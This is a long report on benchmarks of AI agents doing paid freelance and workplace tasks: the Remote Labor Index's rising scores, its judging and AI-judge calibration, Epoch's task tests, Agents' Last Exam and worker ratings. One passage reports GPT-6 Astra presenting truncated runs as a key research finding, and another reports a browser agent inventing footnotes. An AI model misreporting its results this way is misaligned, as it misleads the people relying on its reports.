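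According to Scale AI, agents tend to do well when they create something from scratch and badly at complex editing or precise, multi-step briefs. That is plausible, but separating vocals and joining audio tracks are both editing. The evidence is also limited. The six systems had 25 passes in total, but several may have passed the same project, so the passes could cover as few as six different projects.

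### A mix that leans toward design

Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and game development are among the index's largest categories. Brand and Burnham attribute this to the requirement that judges be able to see or hear the result in a web viewer. Much ordinary software work doesn't meet this requirement. For example, the researchers excluded back-end development, which is work on the parts of a website that users never see. With writing projects also missing, the index leaves out much of the work that agents did best in 2025.

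Mazeika and colleagues maintain that the index is much closer to real freelance work than earlier benchmarks. They have good evidence on length, since their projects took a similar time on average to 275 jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers. Their evidence on the type of work is weaker. They had a language model sort the names of Upwork's categories into software, research and writing, and everything else, which gave each category equal weight regardless of how many jobs it contained. They acknowledge in the appendix that actual jobs lean more toward software.

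Leaving out some kinds of writing and software work could have lowered the score considerably. If, to use invented figures, that work made up a fifth of all freelance projects and agents passed half of it, an agent that scored 2.5% on the rest would have an overall rate of 12%. Because the published score is so close to zero, even moderate success on the excluded work would raise it substantially. Excluding work that depends on talking to clients probably raised the score, since agents would have struggled with much of it. The researchers accept that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people on the excluded kinds of work.

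### Software, time and money in the first round

Professionals would make the earbuds clips in 3D software with a visual interface. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University told The Washington Post that agents usually try to produce such images by writing code, because training has made them best at text and programming. The test conditions gave them little reason to do otherwise. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that some agents used, and that little relevant software came installed. Agents that worked from a command line were strongly encouraged to use particular AI tools, including a video generator that rendered text badly. Sessions were also limited to one hour.

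The average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, and no run reached the $30 limit. A client who would pay a freelancer $633 could afford to spend far more, for instance on running the agent several times or having a second model criticize the result. The first round therefore measured what agents did in one quick attempt, and they may have been capable of much better work.

The researchers say they tuned the prompts and gave the agents suitable tools to measure their best performance fairly. For example, they told Sonnet 4.5 to take screenshots of its files and check their quality. They also ran GPT-5 both on the desktop and from the command line, and published the better result. It passed four projects from the command line and two on the desktop, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign that models could not yet make full use of a desktop. A difference of two projects is too small to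 show that, and the Elo ratings of the two setups were only five points apart.

The conditions later improved, and by July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software, yet scored only about 4%. Since a newer model scored that low under better conditions, the original conditions probably lowered the October systems' scores by a few percentage points at most, although a gain of that size could still have doubled them.

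### A standard set by one freelancer

Each project has one human deliverable, and the researchers kept only projects in which it met the brief, so the human score is 100% by construction. Nobody gave the briefs to a second freelancer to see how often that person's work would pass. In METR's study of code, maintainers rejected 32% of human fixes that their own projects had once accepted, and a similar check here would very likely put the human rate below 100% too. The original freelancers may also have been able to ask the client questions, which the agents could not. To compensate, the freelancer who had done each job supplied its brief and files, and the researchers checked that nothing necessary was missing.

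The rating scale also has no score for work that is weaker than the freelancer's but still good enough for a client to accept. On GDPval, about 48% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were like this. An RLI judge has to give such work either a 1, even though a client would accept it, or a 2, even though it isn't as good as the freelancer's. This can't have mattered much in October 2025, because most deliverables had obvious faults, but it will affect scores more as agents get closer to producing work that clients would accept.

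Judges also know which deliverable is the agent's. Their training covers typical faults of AI work, such as unreadable text in images. This helps them find real errors quickly, but it could make them stricter with an agent than with a person. GDPval and METR's code study both tried to hide who had done the work.

### Epoch AI's assessment

The entry *Remote Labor Index* in Epoch AI's public benchmark collection carries the label "Not enough info". Epoch gives no reasons there, so the label is neither an endorsement nor a criticism. In its general notes on the collection, Epoch says that it knows less detail about benchmarks that other organizations run and relies on the benchmarks' developers to verify the scores. That reliance is unusually strong for the RLI because outsiders can examine only ten of the 240 projects and can't repeat the judging on the rest.

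In their review, Brand and Burnham consider the RLI more realistic than GDPval because its tasks were real jobs, but they have the same doubt about its judges as about GDPval's graders. The RLI paper describes training videos, written instructions and the standard of a "reasonable client", but no clients took part in the judging. No one has tested whether the people who commissioned the projects would have made the same decisions.

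## How the Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index did acceptable work on six of the 240 freelance projects. About a year later, the best agent did acceptable work on 99. Most of the rise came in July and November 2026, and in July the researchers changed the test conditions as well as the models.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% interval |
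|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 13.6% to 23.3% |
| By November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16.2% to 26.4% |
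| By November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 16.5% to 26.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35.2% to 47.6% |

The project counts and intervals follow from the rates, by the same formula as for the first round.

Scores barely rose at first. GPT-5.2 passed six projects, no more than Manus had in October, although it won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval. A newer version of Manus passed seven. Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork scaffold, then took the lead with ten. The Center for AI Safety listed that as the previous record when it published the three July results.

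Agents' work also improved in ways that the automation rate doesn't measure. One client wanted a copy of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. For a tree-care company's one-minute animated advertisement, the newer models' animation was smoother and better synchronised with the client's voice-over. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would still have rejected Fable 5's work on both projects.

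The score counts only deliverables that meet the client's standard. If many deliverables fall just short of it, a moderate improvement can make a lot of them acceptable at once, which may partly explain why the score more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

### Two July scores for Fable 5

Reports from July 2026, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's page now gives 15.8%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that the 16.1% score covers only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls cut off access to Fable 5 in June and interrupted the evaluation.

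A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 passes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6% (35 of 240), still well ahead of Opus 4.8. If it had passed them all, it would have scored 23.8%. The Center for AI Safety said that the missing projects were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, so there was little reason to expect either extreme. The later score of 15.8% means 38 passes out of 240, which implies that Fable 5 passed three of the 22, about as many as expected from its pass rate on the other 218.

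### Who measured the November scores

Anthropic published the 41.3% score when it launched Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that the company's comparison also included scores of about 21.3% for its own Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The two lower figures have independent support. Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the human judging, lists Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and Astra at 20.83% on its leaderboard, with Fable 5.1 third at 17.92%. That version of the leaderboard has no entry for Fable 5.2. Hinchcliffe credits the benchmark to Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety but does not say who ran the test of Fable 5.2 or judged its work. Scale was probably involved, since 230 of the projects are private and Scale invites developers to contact it to have a model evaluated. A score of 41.3% also matches a whole number of projects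 out of 240 (99), as it should if Fable 5.2 attempted the full set. But until Scale lists the score, the only source for it is the company that sells the model.

If the figure is right, luck in the choice of projects is very unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 passed 99 projects and Opus 5.5 passed 51. The evidence for a real difference would be weakest if no project was passed by both, but even then, two equally good models would produce a split this uneven only about once in 10,000 times. Opus 5.5 and Astra are one project apart, which is too small a gap to show which is better.

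### What changed in the test

The Center for AI Safety wrote that it wanted to avoid understating what the models can do. By July 2026, almost all of the test conditions had changed since the first round.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A Linux desktop, or a command line with selected AI tools | Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's, each with an added tool for operating the desktop |
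| Software | Little relevant software installed | More than 30 professional applications |
| Time limit | One hour per session | 24 hours per project |
| Spending limit | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review before submission | None by a second agent | A second agent criticizes the work |

The added desktop tool takes a screenshot, lets the agent click or type, and takes another screenshot to show the result. The agent can therefore work in the 3D program Blender, the image editor GIMP or the music-notation program MuseScore, instead of writing code to imitate them. Each agent also ran at a high reasoning setting and could use a powerful graphics processor for projects that involved rendering or video.

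Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the second agent, called the critic, reviews it. The critic opens the files as a demanding client would, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. Mazeika and colleagues had blamed many failures in 2025 on agents not checking and correcting their work, a weakness this loop addresses. The Center for AI Safety reports that the loop improves results and lets the agents use extra budget to produce better deliverables, but it does not give scores with and without the critic.

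### Better models and better elicitation

Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, up from 4.17% for Opus 4.6, but it also had a different scaffold, a critic and probably more money and time. The Center for AI Safety did not rerun any older model under the July conditions, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the newer model and how much from the other changes.

Rerunning Opus 4.6 in the July setup would do much to separate the effect of the setup from that of the newer model. If Opus 4.6 scored 7%, the setup would account for 2.8 of the 4.2 points gained, and the newer model for about 1.3. If it scored 4.5%, nearly all the gain would come from the newer model. The published results are compatible with both outcomes.

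Even that leaves something out, because the model and the setup may reinforce each other. A critic's complaint about a badly modelled ring, for example, helps only if the agent can model a better one. A full comparison would run both the older and the newer model in both the old and the new setup, for four measurements in total. Removing one feature of the new setup at a time, beginning with the critic, would then show which features matter. Each run would need human judges again, and probably several repetitions, since the difference is only ten projects. Epoch AI's rerun of older models on SWE-bench Verified was much cheaper because a program did the grading.

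The July results allow a partial comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Both ran in Claude Code with a critic, and Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects. The remaining difference in conditions was the budget. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 three times as much because Fable 5 costs more per token (the unit of text companies bill by), and a $50 limit would have cut off too many of its projects. This is a sensible way to measure what each model can do, but less suitable for measuring what a client gets for a given sum.

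Price differences also complicate the later comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the new models at $8 per million tokens they read and $40 per million they write. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives $10 and $50 for the 5.1 versions. If Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both had a limit of $150 per project, Fable 5.2 could read and write 25% more text. That is unlikely to explain a rise from 43 passes to 99, especially since many projects should finish below the limit.

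Spending more doesn't always raise the score, either. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of mergeable code, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at its maximum setting, where it scored lower than at the setting just below. So no single setup works best for every model, and a developer that knows its own model well has an advantage in finding the right one.

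Elicitation probably explains a good part of the modest gains up to Opus 4.8 and a much smaller part of the later gains. Claude Opus 4.5 already had better software and more time than the first agents, but scored only about 4%. If Scale kept the July conditions, the rise from 8.3% to 21.3% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 came from better models, as did most of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

### The AI judge that accepted too much

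Human judging gets more expensive as agents' work improves, because judges can no longer reject most deliverables at a glance. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety tried out an AI agent as a judge. The agent inspected the freelancer's files and the AI's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version.

The researchers calibrated the AI judge on four earlier systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human judges had accepted 3.3% of the systems' combined work, so the researchers set a single threshold at which the AI judge accepted about the same share. They then used the judge on two models that were not part of the calibration.

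| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Counted in whole projects, the AI judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people accepted 15. People therefore rejected at least 28 (about two thirds) of the 43 that the judge accepted. For Opus 4.8, they rejected at least 25 of the 45 that the judge accepted.

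The calibration could not have revealed this problem, because matching an overall rate of 3.3% fixes how many deliverables the judge accepts but not which ones. A judge that relied mostly on appearance could have met the target as long as nearly all the work looked bad. Once GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced work that looked good and had less obvious faults, the judge accepted far too much of it at the same threshold.

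GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign is an example. It included an attractive picture from an image generator, but the actual 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures. An AI judge that is as poor at using 3D software as the agents it grades will miss that. The Center for AI Safety does not say how many of the mistaken acceptances were of this kind.

The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. This is only moderate evidence because there were so few models, and the judge gave the two new ones nearly the same score even though people scored them differently. The judge might be good enough to check whether a new version of a model has improved, but a score like 41.3% has to come from human graders.

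The same weakness probably limits the critic in the July setup, which is also an agent that inspects files and decides whether they would satisfy a client. If it overlooks faults as often as the AI judge did, it will often stop asking for revisions too early. A critic that could use Blender competently might raise the scores further.

The human judging should also be checked again, because the 94.4% agreement was measured in 2025, when almost every deliverable failed and judges could agree often by chance. On Fable 5.2's work, two judges who each accepted a random 41.3% of deliverables would agree only about 52% of the time, so high agreement would now be good evidence that judges can recognize acceptable work.

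### Success did not fall with project length

METR's time horizon is based on the observation that models do worse on tasks that take people longer. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index by grouping the projects according to how long the freelancer had needed. Agents' success stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

Under METR's formula, the pass rate should have fallen steeply as projects got longer. If a model passes 16% of projects at the median length of 11.5 hours, and its curve is as steep as the one METR fitted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it should pass 52% of two-hour projects and 2% of 100-hour projects.

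The success rate predicted from time horizons is also too high. METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, which predicts success on roughly half of projects of median length, but Opus 4.6 passed only 4.17% of the projects in the index. METR's estimate was very uncertain, but even its lower limit of 5.3 hours would predict 32%, assuming the same curve relating success to project length. Part of the discrepancy comes from grading, since METR used programs and the index uses human judges, but much of it must come from differences in the kind of work.

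In a collection as varied as the Remote Labor Index, whether an agent can complete a project depends far more on the skill it requires than on its length. According to the Center for AI Safety, current agents can't transcribe a piece of music or play through a game to test it, though a professional can sometimes do either quickly. The Center also notes that agents can take minutes to finish a piece of digital art or a program that would take a person hours.

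Length may still matter within one kind of work. If the short projects in the index include many that need hearing or fast reactions, and the long ones include more code, the effects of length and kind of work could cancel out in the total. Testing this would mean fitting a curve for each category. The 240 projects cover 23 categories, or about ten each, and at Fable 5's success rate fewer than two of those ten pass. Fable 5.2's 99 passes would allow a better test, but still a weak one. Errors in the times freelancers reported would also flatten the relation between length and success, because they would put some projects in the wrong groups.

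So a forecaster can't predict when agents will do this work by extending METR's trend until the time horizon passes 29 hours, the average length of a project in the index. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about as long as the median project and failed almost all of the projects. A low score on the index also doesn't refute METR's trend in software.

Extending the index's own trend is also unreliable. The best score doubled about every three months over the year, but one more doubling from 41.3% would bring it to 83%, and the next would exceed 100%. For this reason, Hinchcliffe warns against projecting the pace forward. The last projects may also be the hardest, and some may be impossible to pass because the judges would reject even another freelancer's work.

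### The index and the freelance market

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published the day after Fable 5.2's launch, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting as people use AI more. Clients ask for AI in more kinds of work and combine tasks in new ways, and AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This is a more mixed change than the drop in hiring that might be expected if agents can do two fifths of the projects in the index. Both companies have an interest in that picture, since OpenAI sells the models and Upwork earns money when clients hire people.

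SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through almost 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Clients also moved toward cheaper workers, so a freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, job history and client ratings became worse ones.

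Small jobs seem to have suffered most. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Upwork's management acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. In the first half of the year, entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, but average income per contract fell by 13%. This needn't conflict with OpenAI's finding of larger budgets, because AI-related projects can be larger than others even if the projects in one group are getting smaller.

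With a median price of $200, more than half of the index's projects also fall in the price range where Upwork saw the damage. But demand fell before agents could do such projects. The UCLA data end when the best score on the index was around 4%, so full automation can hardly have caused the 7% drop in demand by then. Demand also falls when a client writes a product description with ChatGPT instead of posting the job, which doesn't require an agent to complete a whole project. The index wouldn't capture this anyway, because it excludes content writing. According to 虎嗅网, writing projects on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025, more than IT or translation projects.

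A high automation rate can also leave the market unchanged for a while. Consider a client who tries an agent first and pays the freelancer's fee F only if the agent fails. With success rate w and a cost of c per attempt, the client saves money on average only if

c < w × F

An attempt at a $200 project is worth up to $32 with Fable 5, which succeeds 15.8% of the time, and up to $83 with Fable 5.2, which succeeds 41.3% of the time. The July tests allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per attempt, though most attempts may well have cost less. The client also has to check every result, and checking a 3D model takes time and skill that many clients hire a freelancer to supply. At the index's average project price of $633, the limit for Fable 5.2 rises to $261, so agents may make financial sense on large jobs first.

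More competition among freelancers can also push down prices, whatever agents can do. In a survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers, Upwork (2026) found that 38% freelanced, up from 28% a year earlier. The index uses a fixed set of projects that clients ordered before they had capable agents, so it doesn't include the new AI-related projects that OpenAI and Upwork describe. The UCLA data end in March 2026, so they don't cover how clients respond to an agent that passes 41.3% of the index's projects.

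## Newer tests built from working tasks

Every project in the Remote Labor Index came with a brief complete enough for a stranger to work from. Employees seldom get such a brief, and have to know the house style, find the right files and anticipate a manager's objections. In 2026, Epoch AI tested agents on this kind of work, using tasks its own staff had done.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

Epoch AI reports that its researcher Anson Ho made the first attempt in February 2026. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each of three tasks that he or his colleagues had already done. One was the newsletter article. After giving Claude about forty comments on it, he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

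Another task was to rebuild a web page. Epoch has an economic model of AI automation called GATE, with more than forty parameters that visitors to its website can change to see how the graphs respond. Ho gave Claude Code the paper behind the model, the original page and a description of each graph. Claude Code built a working site, but many of its predictions differed widely from the real model's, and it lacked a feature for comparing two sets of parameters.

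The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack and publish it, which takes a person about two hours of tedious work. Claude, running in a web browser, could not copy the whole text at once. On a second try, it began reading the document one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

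Ho then forecast when an agent would succeed on its first try. He gave a 10% chance by the end of 2026 for the web page and for publishing, and 5% for the article, where he allowed two rounds of comments. He expected the chance to reach 50% by late 2027 for the web page, mid-2028 for publishing, and late 2028 or early 2029 for the article. Ho finds writing an article easier than building such a page, but he expected AI to take longer to learn it because good writing is hard to measure and AI companies have less to gain from it. By his figures, the US has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000 and about 350,000 people in writing jobs at around $70,000, so total pay is roughly nine times as large for software.

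Agents have since become much better at operating a screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. To play it, an agent has to click on the right things over a long stretch. A game with fixed rules is a much tidier problem than Substack's footnotes, but Ho's forecast for the publishing task may prove too cautious.

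### Epoch's eleven tasks

Ho's attempt grew into the Epoch Automation Reports, a set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. In October 2026 Hong and Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

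Epoch graded the results with a rubric, a list of what it would look for in an employee's version. A model that met every item could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this need not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since the items they met may have been the easier ones. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

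Astra made one mistake of this kind in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget (the amount of text each model may produce before the software cuts it off) too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who opened a few of the failed runs would probably have seen that the text simply stopped. Someone would have fixed a software crash, but a reader of Astra's report could easily have believed the false finding.

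Fable 5.1 failed differently on a graphics task. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much information into one graph that the graph communicated nothing well. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart. The designer had learned from similar examples what to leave out, which is hard to explain in instructions.

Epoch had already removed the task of making basic charts from the set because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for finding weaknesses, but it also hides progress. If the chart task had stayed and Fable 5.1 had earned full marks on it, its average would have risen from 65% over 11 tasks to about 68% over 12. More importantly, one task in 12 would have been fit to hand over, instead of none in 11.

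A second round followed on November 17, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A week before the second round, Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous best (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's score on the Remote Labor Index. Both results can be right, because a model can improve and still fail an all-or-nothing standard if one serious fault remains.

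### How far Epoch's result carries

Eleven tasks are too few to estimate how much of Epoch's work agents could do. Even if the tasks were a random sample of that work, zero successes in 11 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence. The sample also wasn't random, since someone chose the tasks and Epoch dropped the chart task because a model could do it.

The tasks also come from a single employer, Epoch, a small research organisation that studies AI and publishes for demanding readers. A company that needs a passable graph for an internal meeting might have accepted the one Fable 5.1 made. But Epoch's work happens almost entirely on computers, and its staff know the models well, so agents would probably be harder to use in many other workplaces.

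Epoch's staff set the standard for work they do themselves. They have a reason to be strict when judging whether a machine can replace them, and they may mark down work that merely differs from their own habits. They also know which mistakes each model is likely to make. Their advantage over the judges of the Remote Labor Index, who only imagine what a client would accept, is that they would have to publish the result under their own name. Their decision to use AI for basic charts shows that they do hand work over when it is good enough.

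A more important limitation is that Epoch compared the models with its standard for employees, not with what a new employee produces on a first attempt without asking questions. Giving the same 11 tasks to a few recent hires under the same conditions would show how much of the missing 35% is due to the agents and how much to the single attempt.

### How experts built Agents' Last Exam

Epoch's test is small partly because people have to read and judge everything. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, has over a thousand tasks and no human judges. In the paper *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's benchmark gains have not led to economically meaningful use in many professions, largely because common benchmarks don't measure sustained performance on real, valuable work.

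More than 250 industry experts helped build the benchmark. Its tasks cover 55 fields in 13 groups, which the researchers defined using the US government's classification of occupations, leaving out physical work. Dawn Song of Berkeley, who announced the benchmark in June 2026, wrote in a post quoted in the newsletter *AI #172* that every task comes from a real project that an expert had already completed. The builders then turned each project into a test whose outcome can be checked objectively.

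Suppose a test is based on a job in which an accountant traced the errors in a company's books. The agent would receive the ledgers and bank statements, and the grader would check whether it found the right discrepancies and reached the right final balance. The grader would not assess whether the accompanying letter was tactful or whether the client could follow the explanation, unless the test's builders had found a way to check those qualities.

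Snorkel AI, an AI data company that helped fund the project and contributed to it, reports more than 300 experts and over 1,500 tasks so far, with a target of 5,000 tasks. Agents can earn partial credit on a task, so results can be reported either as the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement or as the average score.

### Scores from June to November 2026

The table shows the first leaderboard, as reported in The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, and a later one from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page. It also includes a November figure from LLM Reference's score-tracking page, *Agents' Last Exam*.

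| Date | Agent | Full passes | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | – |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% | 63.2% |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Sol in Codex | 32.2% | 56.5% |
| November 2026, version 1.1 | A Google model in Antigravity CLI | – | 75.8% |

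The 75.8% is an average of partial marks, so it is comparable to Opus 5.5's 63.2% average rather than its 38.2% full-pass rate. Google DeepMind calculated it for its own model, with a five-hour limit. It also used a newer version of the benchmark, which according to Snorkel AI has 122 tasks, or about two for each field, while the earlier public set had 147. The rise from 63.2% to 75.8% may therefore partly reflect a different selection of tasks. Full-pass rates are easier to interpret, and the best one rose from 24.0% to 38.2% in a few months.

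With about 147 tasks, each of these pass rates has a margin of error of seven or eight points. Opus 5.5's lead over Astra is about six tasks, and the two-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 in June is about three, so either could easily be luck. The near-tie between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 is still surprising, because a month later Fable 5 passed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. That index contains a lot of visual design, while Agents' Last Exam has more fields where a result is right or wrong, so Fable 5's advantage may lie mostly in visual design. The two tests also used different scaffolds and budgets.

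Running the benchmark is cheap compared with hiring an expert. In June, Song put the cost per task at about $15.70 for Fable 5 and $3.80 for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5's later run cost an estimated $1,340 and took almost 183 hours. If it covered the 147 public tasks once, that is about $9 and 75 minutes per task. GPT-6 Sol's run cost $318, less than a quarter as much, and its pass rate was six points lower.

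An overall pass rate of 38.2% combines results from tasks of very different difficulty. Sun and colleagues report that agents fully pass less than 1% of tasks in the hardest tier, averaged over many combinations of models and scaffolds. The best agent could be doing better than that average, but nearly all of the passes come from the easier tiers, so the overall score depends heavily on how many hard tasks the builders include.

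### From a real project to an exam question

Real projects are a good starting point, but turning one into an exam changes it. The expert has to decide what material the agent receives, which removes a search that may have taken up much of the original job. The result must also be checkable, so experts will tend to choose past projects with definite answers. They will also tend to choose ones difficult enough to be worth including in a "last exam". Both choices make the benchmark less like ordinary work. Definite answers make the tasks easier for agents and unusual difficulty makes them harder, so the net effect on scores is unknown.

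Objective grading also doesn't establish whether an employer would use the result. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified, which is also graded objectively. If the checks in Agents' Last Exam miss as much, the share of usable results is well below 38.2%. The checks may also be too strict in places, such as when a professional could reasonably have solved the problem another way. The contributing experts could review a sample of the passes and failures by hand to determine which error is larger.

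Kan and colleagues object to the benchmark's choice of fields, as they do to GDPval's. A more practical problem is that it has at most a few public tasks per field, so a law firm or a hospital can learn little from it about how agents would perform there.

Sun and colleagues hope the benchmark will help close the gap between high scores and economic effect. It could do so by giving developers something more useful to train for, but a more realistic test does not by itself remove the obstacles agents meet in a workplace.

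### Workers rate AI on more than 3,000 tasks

The most favourable of the broad studies comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI work on over 3,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They published preliminary results in March 2026, with a larger survey still under way. An unnamed technology company and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy funded the work.

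The researchers had GPT-4 go through the database and keep the tasks on which it estimated a language model would save at least 10% of the time. They wrote two concrete versions of each remaining task and gave each version to five of more than 40 models. People with experience in the job said whether the version was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated each model's answer from 1 to 9 as a manager might see it. Answers rated 1 to 3 were not useful, and those rated 4 to 6 needed edits. The study counts a rating of 7 or more as a success. A 7 meant "minimally sufficient" without edits, an 8 meant average quality, and a 9 meant superior quality.

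By that standard the models succeeded 60% of the time. The researchers fitted a curve that relates the chance of success p to the human time T, in minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(T)

They fitted similar curves for the stricter standards. The percentages below follow from the three curves.

| Standard | One-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 63% | 56% |
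| At least average | 52% | 45% |
| Superior | 28% | 24% |

These results pool all the models, including small, old ones such as Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. The best models of the time did better, and their success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The newest models in the sample, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now several generations old.

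### A flat curve and a fast doubling time

In Mertens and colleagues' results, success depends only weakly on task length. A tenfold increase in length lowers the odds of success by about 27%, so a 60% chance drops to about 52%. On the curve that METR fitted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same increase cuts the odds by 90%, which would lower a 60% chance to 13%. Mertens and colleagues compare METR's picture to a crashing wave, in which models quickly go from failing at tasks of a certain length to doing nearly all of them, and their own to a rising tide, in which models slowly get better at everything.

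One possible explanation they offer is that a task gets harder with length if each step depends on the one before, because an early mistake then ruins the rest. That applies to a week spent tracking down one fault in a program, but not to a week spent writing forty separate product descriptions. Rough time estimates or the mixing of different kinds of work could also have flattened the curve, as they could have on the Remote Labor Index, where success did not fall with length either. But Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each group of occupations, and found a statistically significant decline in only about a quarter of them.

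When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, the time horizon makes progress look larger than it is. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, even faster than in METR's data. Yet doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points when that rate is near 50%. Three doublings in a year therefore raise the success rate by about seven points. Mertens and colleagues directly estimate a gain of 8 to 11 points a year, which is substantial but much less dramatic than a horizon that grows from half a day to a week.

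If the trend continued, models would do most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. The researchers consider this a fast scenario because progress may slow. Near-perfect work would take considerably longer. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years, and at that pace it would take 12 to 16 years to fall from 35% to 1%.

### Why the workers' ratings are so favourable

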